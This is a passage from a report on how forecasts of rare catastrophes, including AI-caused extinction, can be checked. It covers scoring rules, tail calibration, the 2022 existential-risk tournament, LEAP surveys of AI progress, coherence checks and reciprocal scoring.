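Waghmare and Ziegel describe the usual way to compare two forecasters, which is to score both on the same cases. This matters a great deal for F and G, because nearly all the luck in their scores comes from questions on which they agree. If an event has a true probability of 40%, both say 40% and receive the same score, whatever happens. Their scores on such events cancel exactly when they answer the same questions, but if they answered different questions, one of them could have a lucky run.

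The following calculation is original to this report. Among questions with a true probability below ε, G's average extra log penalty is still ε/4. The variance of the difference between the two scores comes mainly from the few events that happen, and is the average of p × (ln(ε/p))², which is also ε/4. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when its average advantage is z = 1.645 times the standard error, so the number of questions needed is N = z² × (ε/4) ÷ (ε/4)² = 4z²/ε. For a 1% floor, that is about 1,100 questions. If these questions are mixed in with all the others, only one in a hundred is relevant, so the number needed rises to 4z²/ε², or about 110,000.

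For the Brier score, the average difference on rare events is ε²/3 and its variance is about ε³/3, which gives 3z²/ε.

| | Different questions | Same questions | Same questions, all below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 8z²/ε⁴, about 2 billion | 4z²/ε², about 110,000 | 4z²/ε, about 1,100 |
| Brier score | 0.7z²/ε⁶, about 2 trillion | 3z²/ε², about 80,000 | 3z²/ε, about 800 |

The figures in the last column come from approximating the total score with a bell curve, which is rough when only four to six of the events would happen. They are still accurate enough to show that the requirement for the Brier score falls by a factor of more than a billion, and that its apparent disadvantage against the log score disappears.

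G also exaggerates only mildly, because the true probability on the affected questions averages 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about a forecaster who gives 1% to events whose real chance is one in a million. That forecaster is easier to detect. Suppose they rate 300 independent events at 1% each. If those ratings were right, the chance that none of the events happens would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the real chance of each event is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, and that result would already be evidence against the 1% ratings.

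An average score over a mixed set of questions can hide how well a forecaster predicts rare events. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others gets about 0.1, which is a better score. Organisers can avoid this by scoring the rare events separately, as long as they select those questions by their forecasts rather than their outcomes.

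### Where the cases run out

The smaller the forecast probability, the more events are needed to test it. About 3/ε events without an occurrence count against a forecast of ε, so a forecast of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. Earthquake forecasters already face this problem. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, compare a forecast of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 3,000 for each of 10,000 areas. When the higher figure is the true one, it gets the better score about 87% of the time, by this report's calculation. But to show that the lead isn't luck, Serafini and colleagues also require a 95% confidence interval that excludes a tie, and the data meet that standard in only 21% of cases with the Brier score and 30% with the log score.

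The events must also be independent. If 300 forecasts all depend on whether one war breaks out, either most of the events happen or none do, so 300 events that don't happen amount to little more than one observation. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, many political and economic questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election. A forecaster who assumed one winner and guessed right could expect to beat a well-calibrated rival.

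Finally, the events must be comparable to the one people care about. Forecasts about three hundred volcanoes that didn't erupt wouldn't show whether a forecaster exaggerates the risk from AI.

A few hundred or a few thousand suitable events can reveal systematic overestimation of tail risks, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that it is "simply empirically undetectable" is wrong as a general statement. The claim is right for human extinction caused by AI, because nobody has even one comparable case with a known outcome. No scoring rule can make up for that lack of cases, including one that penalizes exaggeration more severely.

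### The high end of the range

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the log score encourages high estimates. The penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is infinite, while the penalty for giving 1% to something that doesn't happen is tiny. They conclude that a forecaster with a range of estimates should rationally choose the higher end.

A proper rule doesn't reward this. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The expected penalty for any report is an average over the three possibilities. The true probability enters the formula only as a multiplier, so for a given report that average depends only on the mean of the three, 0.37%, which is therefore the best report.

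| Report | Expected log penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0342 |
| 0.1% (the median) | 0.0266 |
| 0.37% (the mean) | 0.0244 |
| 1% (the high end) | 0.0271 |

In this example, reporting the high end gives an even worse expected score than reporting the median. The penalty for missing a disaster is large, but the forecaster expects to incur it rarely, and a proper rule balances the penalty's size against its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise write in a footnote that the score encourages a forecaster to report the mean of their distribution. They add that the median may be closer to what people intuitively mean by a "true belief".

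When a range covers several orders of magnitude, the largest values dominate the mean, which here is almost four times the median. A reader who takes 0.37% to be the middle of the forecaster's range would be misled. But the figure is not an exaggeration, because a forecaster who thinks the three possibilities are equally likely believes the disaster has a 0.37% chance of happening.

### When the record is wrong

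Paleka and colleagues point out that the recorded answers to forecasting questions are often wrong, although the discussion so far has assumed they are correct. The betting platform Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions mistakenly or controversially, and earlier work that used an automated search tool to look up outcomes had an error rate of 1–5%.

Errors in recording outcomes hardly matter for a forecast of 50%, but they can be far larger than a forecast of one in a million. If the scorer records the wrong answer with probability η, an event with true probability p is recorded as a "yes" with probability η + (1 − 2η)p. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting this probability instead of p, so in this sense the errors make the rule improper. With an error rate of 0.5%, the best report for a one-in-a-million event is about 0.5%, which is 5,000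 times its true probability.

Paleka and colleagues calculate how this affects the log score when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the story of F and G. They compare a forecaster who reports the truth with a more cautious one who never goes below a floor t or above 1 − t. The best floor is 2η/(1 + 2η), where η is the error rate. An error rate of 0.5% makes the best floor about 1%, the same as G's. (G has no matching ceiling of 99%, but the same argument applies at each end.) At error rates of 1% and 5%, the best floors are about 2% and 9%, so G's habit is an advantage under these conditions.

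The 300-event check is just as fragile. If scorers wrongly record a "yes" 0.5% of the time, they have a 78% chance of recording at least one false "yes" across 300 events that never happened. A single false "yes" reverses the ranking, giving a total log penalty of about 7.6 to the forecaster who said 1% every time and 13.8 to the one who correctly said one in a million. Before using a score to compare very small probabilities, the scorer would need to check every recorded "yes" by hand, which is feasible when there are only a few.

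### Testing the extremes separately

Many forecasts concern an amount, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the number of deaths in an epidemic, and give a probability to every possible value. The tail of such a forecast covers the extreme values. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019), Brehmer and Strokorb proved that for any proper scoring rule, someone can construct a forecast with the wrong tail whose expected score is as close as they like to that of the true distribution. This is how Hannaoui summarizes their result in *Assessing the Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2026).

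This can happen if a forecaster takes a perfect forecast and moves a tiny share of the probability to a distribution with much larger extremes. For large enough outcomes, almost all the probability in the new forecast then comes from the wrong distribution. But outcomes that large are so rare that the average score barely changes. A proper scoring rule still gives the true distribution the best expected score, but the difference can be too small to notice.

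Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, therefore propose testing the extremes directly. The tester picks a high threshold, such as 50 millimetres of rain in a day, and makes two checks:

- *Occurrence.* Add up the probabilities that the forecasts gave to exceeding the threshold, and compare the total with the number of times it was exceeded. If the probabilities add up to 20, there should be about 20 such days.
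- *Severity.* On the days that exceeded the threshold, look at how far they went beyond it. About half should lie above the median that the forecast implied for such days, about a tenth should lie in its top tenth, and so on.

A forecast is tail calibrated if it passes both checks in the limit as the threshold rises towards the largest possible value. It needs to pass both because, as Allen and colleagues show with an example, a forecaster can be right on average about how often outcomes exceed the threshold but badly wrong about how far they exceed it.

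Only the occurrence check applies to yes-or-no events, such as the 300 in the example. Forecasts of 1% for each event add up to three expected occurrences, but none happened.

The test avoids the weakness that Brehmer and Strokorb found in scoring rules, but it needs a lot of data. When Hannaoui applied it to forecasts of weekly flu admissions to American hospitals, 56 weeks of data left about one week above the 99th percentile, so he had to pool many locations. He found models with similar scores but different tail behaviour, which an ordinary ranking would have missed. In simulations he reports, it took roughly 100,000 observations to confirm tail calibration at thresholds from the 95th percentile upwards, even for a perfect forecast. Nobody can set the threshold above the largest event on record, so the test can't show whether titotal's curve for terrorist attacks still holds at death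 tolls millions of times larger than any so far.

### Scores that only survivors receive

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty because the forecaster expects to be scored whatever happens. But nobody can score a forecast of extinction if extinction happens, and even unlimited data about smaller disasters wouldn't change that.

Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has probability q and reports p. With the Brier score, the penalty is p² if humanity survives, and there is no penalty if it doesn't, because nobody is left to score the forecast. The expected penalty is (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = 0 for every q below 1. With the log score, the expected penalty is −(1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is also smallest at p = 0. Someone who is 90% sure of extinction and someone who thinks it impossible should therefore both report 0% if they care only about their score. Forecasters can still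 report what they believe, but these scoring rules give them no incentive to do so.

Bets on extinction have the same defect, so *scrooge mcduck's shortform* compares prices for such questions on the play-money site Manifold to opinion polls. The distortion can spread to other questions. The toy model in *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* has a contract that pays $1 in half of all cases and nothing in a third, while the buyer breaks even in the remaining sixth. A buyer should pay up to 60 cents for this contract, although the event it covers has only a 50% chance. If the remaining sixth stands for extinction, when a lost stake no longer matters to anyone, the market price overstates the event's probability.

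Markets would probably collapse in a catastrophe that left survivors or took time to kill everyone, but *futarchy xrisks and near misses* notes that this isn't certain. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested trading tickets to refuges.

The size of the distortion depends on the probability r that the forecaster will be scored after a catastrophe. If the forecaster believes the catastrophe has probability q, the expected penalty gives weight 1 − q to "no" and weight qr to "yes", so the best report under a proper rule is qr/(1 − q + qr). For a forecaster who believes the chance is 20%, the best report is 0% if r is zero, 2.4% if r is 10%, and 11% if r is 50%. For a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves most institutions working, r might be 95%, and the best report would be 19%, close to the 20% the forecaster believes.

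## Whether accuracy on settled questions carries over to catastrophe

Defenders of an extinction forecast can answer critics who say it can't be checked by pointing to the forecaster's record on other questions. Scott Alexander's case for trusting Samotsvety rests partly on such a record. The argument works only if people who forecast well on questions that are later settled also forecast extinction well. Nobody can test that directly, but researchers can test weaker versions, such as whether skill at forecasting geopolitics carries over to AI, or whether skill at two-year forecasts carries over to twenty-five-year ones.

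### What a calibrated record proves

A calibrated forecaster may know nothing beyond the base rate, like the one who gave every cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope. *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives the example of a forecaster who always puts the chance of rain at 50%. If wet and dry days alternate, that forecaster is calibrated, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can be right every day. The constant forecaster cannot tell wet days from dry ones, an ability statisticians call resolution (not to be confused with a question resolving).

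A forecaster can even be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that some method of forecasting achieves calibration in the long run whatever the weather does. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, sets out a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker", who decides each day whether it will rain:

- The forecaster may announce only round numbers, such as multiples of 10%, so over a fixed number of days each side has a finite number of plans.
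- If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's plan, even one that involved rolling dice, calibration would be easy. The forecaster would announce the probability of rain under that plan each day, rounded.
- The minimax theorem of game theory covers games like this one. If a player has a good reply to every plan the opponent could adopt, then the player also has a single strategy, possibly involving dice, that does as well against all of them.
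- The forecaster therefore has a strategy that is calibrated against every rainmaker, including one whose plan is a complete mystery.

Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the calibration error down to 1/N. That is a thousand days for an error of 10 percentage points and a million days for an error of one point.

The forecaster needs the dice because a rainmaker could exploit a predictable rule, sending rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and sunshine otherwise. Every forecast would then be at least 50 points out. (*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) shows that a forecaster doesn't need dice under a smoother definition of calibration.) The forecaster also has to react to the weather so far, and there is no such feedback for extinction. Forecasters with good records presumably do much more than hedge in this way, but calibration alone can't show that.

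Arguments for catastrophe often have several steps, which makes a calibrated record even weaker evidence, because forecasts can be calibrated for each step and still give the wrong probability for the whole when multiplied. Suppose each of two steps succeeds half the time, and one hidden fault ruins either both or neither. A forecaster who says 50% for each step is calibrated, but multiplying the two forecasts gives 25% for the whole task, which actually succeeds half the time. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove the general point with a different counterexample in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They also tested AI agents on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that averaging over all stages could hide overconfidence that appeared only in late stages. A person's forecasting record could also hide overconfidence about later events if most of its questions concern the next year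 or two.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues analysed, was an attempt to connect accuracy on near-term questions with views about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were specialists, mostly in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other sources of risk. They answered 172 questions with deadlines from 2024 to 2100.

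Superforecasters and specialists first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online within their own groups, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Later stages brought the two groups together. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For questions with deadlines too distant for accuracy prizes, it experimented with paying people who accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and one remembers spending about 90 minutes on a single question about pandemics.

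| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The specialists and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points. But the specialists' figure for extinction by nuclear war was about seven times the superforecasters', a ratio almost as large as the eightfold one for AI.

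The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, despite the payments for persuasion. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. A specialist in AI has no obvious professional reason to be gloomier about nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement may come from people's general outlook. One commenter on the announcement suggests testing participants' personalities.

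The specialists were also an unusual sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement long concerned with human extinction, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Forecasters with strong records disagree about AI catastrophe, so trusting the best records doesn't single out one estimate, even if those records are relevant. Superforecasters earned their title by being accurate, which seems to favor their 0.38% estimate of extinction through AI. But another commenter points out that Samotsvety and the Metaculus community, which also have strong records, give higher probabilities of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster does.

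### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
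| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists gave more probability than the superforecasters to the real outcome in every row. This is some evidence against the premise, because the superforecasters' strong record on other subjects, largely geopolitics, gave them no advantage on these AI questions.

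But the specialists did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. The specialists had expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance.

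Participants of both kinds beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. They did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that then didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly, and the rules do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even this median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

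For extinction, the no-change rule gives a probability of zero. That would have been right in every year of human history, and would stay right until the year humans went extinct. A forecaster who scores as well as this rule on rare events over two years may have good judgment or may just predict "no" most of the time, and readers can't tell which from the score.

### A correlation near zero

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results count equally against the claim that accurate forecasters as a group consider the risk of extinction from AI negligible and the claim that they share the concern of worried specialists.

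The result can't rule out a modest relationship. If all 169 people contributed a score, a correlation of zero would have a margin of error of about 0.15 either way from sampling alone. Luck also affects the scores. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) finds that even 100 questions are too few to reliably reveal differences in long-term accuracy, and here there were 38. If luck accounted for half the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would shrink to 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero.

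The choice of questions may matter more than their number. The participants most and least worried about AI disagreed sharply about extinction, but the tournament's report found surprisingly high agreement between them on 45 shorter-run indicators. If the two camps gave similar answers to the questions that resolve, adding more questions of the same kind would measure each person's skill more precisely but do little to show which camp to believe.

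The correlation is also between accuracy on settled questions and estimates of extinction risk, because nobody knows how accurate those estimates are. It could be zero even if skill carried over completely. Suppose the true risk is 1%, the skilled forecasters all say something between 0.5% and 2%, and the unskilled ones are as likely to say 0.01% as 50%. The two groups could then have the same median, with no correlation between accuracy and estimated risk, although the skilled forecasters are much closer to the truth. A test for this would compare how much forecasters disagree with one another at each level of accuracy. Even close agreement among the best forecasters would be ambiguous, since they may read the same arguments and overlook the same things.

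The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and specialists at 9%. These forecasts differ enough for the outcome to favour one group, but the question is about how soon powerful AI arrives, not whether it would kill anyone.

### Longer horizons

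Few people have scored forecasts that look decades ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, examined old forecasts of this kind and found that vague wording often makes them impossible to judge. Even a precise forecast can become uncheckable if an agency stops collecting the figures needed to score it. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study in which about 38% of technology forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range ones. It also mentions a set of 18 long-range predictions, 13 of which turned out right. These success rates depend heavily on how bold the predictions were, so they can't establish how quickly accuracy generally falls as forecasts look further ahead.

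A better test needs probabilities that people wrote down at the time. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined such judgments, made in 1988 and 1997, about what would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. To give the forecasters a reasonable chance, they chose variables that seldom change. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the Limits on Meliorism*, they say the results undercut the common claim that specialists struggle to beat well-informed generalists.

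This supports a limited version of the track-record argument. Knowledge can help forecasters over decades, at least in a subject with few countries to watch and visible preparations such as reactors and enrichment plants. But it didn't help with all forecasts about slow political change, so a good record in one subject is weak evidence about another until someone tests the connection.

AGI forecasting barely has such a record yet. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They also describe the estimates as unstable. Between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and changes in a question's wording can shift the answer by 10 to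 15 years.

### When a trend breaks

Language models let researchers test transfer on a much larger scale, because dozens of models can be given the same thousand problems. The models are also no longer poor forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the professional forecaster de Neufville (2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition that August. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July that the best agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its own benchmark.

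Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave about 30 models the early part of a series of numbers and asked for a range of possible later values. They correlated forecast quality with each model's general capability. A correlation of 1 would mean that the more capable of any two models always forecast better, and −1 would mean that it always forecast worse.

One test used weekly measles cases in American states between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine. The models were given 12 weeks of rising cases. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.64. It fell to zero at about eight weeks and to −0.41 by 20 weeks. The more capable models had extended the growth and put too much probability on very high numbers, but the typical outbreak had peaked and declined.

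To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated artificial epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health measure reversed them. The correlation was −0.62. With series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop, it was 0.61. The more capable models therefore did worse because of the combination of accelerating growth and a drop, not because of the drop alone. The pattern recurred with COVID-19, the American housing bubble and hyperinflation, but not with influenza, where outbreaks grew less explosively.

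In forecasts about a simulated strategy game, more capable models scored better on whether a quantity would pass a given threshold, but worse when they had to give a range for the quantity itself. The yes-or-no questions hid this problem because a threshold score treats a slight overshoot and a millionfold one alike. In one case, a model's forecast of Brazilian inflation in the 1980s followed the trend, even though its reasoning included the possibility that a currency reform could end the inflation. Its median was about seven million times too high.

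Knowing the subject of a series sometimes helped the models. When Merrill and colleagues told them that a series showed COVID-19 cases in a named country, the correlation rose from −0.49 to 0.39. The correlation didn't change for hyperinflation, although the models almost always recognized the crisis when asked about it directly.

These results are about language models, and people may fail differently. But the results show that a ranking of forecasters at short range can reverse at long range, even on the same series and with the same forecasters. Forecasts of AI have the features that caused trouble, since capabilities have grown very fast and many people expect a break, whether a slowdown or a catastrophe. Someone who has forecast well so far by extending the curve may not be as accurate about such a break.

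### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

AI progress has been hard to predict accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Most worked in AI or had studied it, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
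|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Although this group was very worried about AI, its errors included both overestimates and underestimates of progress, and the largest was an underestimate. Many respondents had also given ranges meant to contain the answer 80% of the time. The ranges did so 77% of the time for FrontierMath but only 58% of the time for revenue. After a year of results, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had scored about the same as those who expected it later. Similarly, accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions hadn't differed much between people with different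 views on extinction.

AI progress has been slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario and estimated that progress on its numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure later revised to about 75%.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed a larger and more varied group since 2025. Its organizers question 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, as well as superforecasters and members of the public (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In April 2026 they asked for the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was then an hour and a half. The median forecast was 3.4 hours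 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey had closed, a new model reached three hours and six minutes (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

Other LEAP forecasts underestimated progress by more. Todd (2026), a member of the panel, reviews them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI scored 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies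 were slightly too optimistic. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters and experts both raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, but the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much. The superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. Willingness to revise is part of forecasting skill, but it helps only when there is new evidence.

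### The Millennium problems

Some of the largest errors concerned mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of this kind. His own forecast on the LEAP panel was a 7% chance that AI would do so by the end of 2027.

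Scientific American reported that an internal OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion, in September 2026. Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026).

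Several groups had recorded forecasts beforehand:

- LEAP's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more.
- In October 2025, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave 3% to a proof by AI, 8% to a proof by people and AI together, and 86% to no proof at all. Only about twenty people had traded.
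- Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035 in June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes result. It had 17 forecasters and required AI to work independently.
- In April 2026, Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* stood at 29% for a solution before 2027. By July AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, as Fortune (2026) reported.

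Low forecasts had been right until shortly before. Forecasters on clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* gave a 1% chance of success before July 2025, and no AI system solved one in that time. Even people with the best access could have been misled. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, although it found a new result on the way.

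The official scores may not show the error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute does, which takes at least two years from publication. A proof from 2026 therefore can't make the 2027 question resolve "yes". The superforecaster, Dan Mayland, had read the rule and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He will beat the experts' median on the 2027 question because of this rule. His better judgment about AI showed in his 2030 forecast, which was twice the panel's median, but that forecast will earn a better score only if the Clay institute acts in time. The Clay institute took seven years to act on the one problem solved earlier.

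Prices in small markets are also noisy. On the same day in July 2025, Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 31% chance of a solution between 2025 and 2029, while a nearly identical question on the same site gave 55%.

The misses on mathematics, benchmarks and revenue are mostly in the same direction, and together they are strong evidence that most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. One mistaken belief about the pace of progress would produce nearly all of these misses, so they don't count as dozens of independent errors.

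How much this should raise someone's estimate of extinction depends on why the estimate was low. Someone who gave 0.38% because they thought powerful AI was a century away now has a reason to revise it. That reason doesn't apply to someone who expected powerful AI soon but thought people would keep control of it, because the part of their forecast that has resolved was correct.

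## Checks that do not wait for the catastrophe

No one has yet been able to check a forecast that people will lose control of AI against an outcome, so researchers have proposed other checks. They test whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other, pay forecasters to predict one another's forecasts, look for earlier events that should change people's minds, or study bets and loans that people repay only if humanity survives.

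### Probabilities that don't fit together

A coherence check needs nothing except a person's own probabilities. Let D be human extinction caused by AI and E some earlier event, such as a serious cyberattack. Extinction can happen either with or without E, so

P(D) = P(E) × P(D given E) + P(not E) × P(D given not E).

The second term can't be negative, so P(D given E) can't exceed P(D)/P(E). This limits how much a warning sign could raise anyone's estimate. The limit is tightest for people who think extinction is unlikely and the warning sign is fairly likely.

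*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), by a product manager at Metaculus, defends forecasts of extinction from AI against Narayanan and Kapoor. It gives a counterexample to the limit, in which two people disagree about the risk and an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day.

| | Extinction, today's estimate | Chance of the attack | Extinction, estimate after the attack | Highest coherent estimate after the attack |
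|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Worried person | 10% | 80% | 10.2% | 12.5% |

The worried person's numbers are coherent, and they imply an estimate of 9.2% if the attack doesn't happen. The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction if it happens already give a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, ten times the sceptic's total.

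Hickman describes the sceptic's change as "a 10x update", but this is probably a mistake, because going from one in a million to one in a thousand is a thousandfold increase. A tenfold increase would end at 1 in 100,000, well within the limit. Hickman's point still holds after the correction, since the sceptic's estimate would rise by a much larger factor than the worried person's because the attack would surprise the sceptic more.

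Even the uncorrected numbers might describe how someone would react to a real attack. The limit applies to the estimate the sceptic expects to hold after learning only that an attack happened, but a real attack would come with details. If a tenth of possible attacks were especially alarming, the sceptic could coherently plan to move to an estimate of 1 in 1,000 after one of those, as long as the others left the estimate near zero.

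A failed check doesn't show which number is wrong. The sceptic could restore coherence by raising the first estimate to at least 1 in 100,000, cutting the chance of the attack to 0.1%, or planning a smaller update. Passing the check proves little, because coherent estimates can still be wrong.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups and pays each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) argues that the easiest way to predict careful forecasters' answers is to work out the right answer, because they will be trying to do the same.

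Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also reward laziness. An organiser might ask three forecasters how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and pay them only if all three give the same number. They could then get paid by all answering zero. The proposed solution needs one forecaster who always works hard, and others who know this. If everybody also believes that hard work leads to the same answer, the others can get paid only by working hard too.

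Their first test used ten questions about 30 June 2021, including that day's oil price, the temperature in Sydney and new Covid-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups, each with $100 prizes, and also recruited 17 superforecasters.

| Group | What decided the prizes | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 433 people | A random draw | −0.34 |
| 423 people | Accuracy | −0.53 |
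| 428 people | Closeness to the superforecasters' answers | −0.52 |
| 17 superforecasters | Accuracy | −0.87 |

The errors are in standard deviations from the random-draw group's mean. People whose prize depended on matching the superforecasters did as well as people whose prize depended on accuracy, though slightly worse on a second measure that counted their whole range of estimates. But the superforecasters were also competing on accuracy, and the answers arrived within weeks. The experiment therefore shows that people can forecast well by trying to match a panel that is itself rewarded for accuracy. A panel forecasting extinction could not be rewarded this way, because there would be no outcome to score it against.

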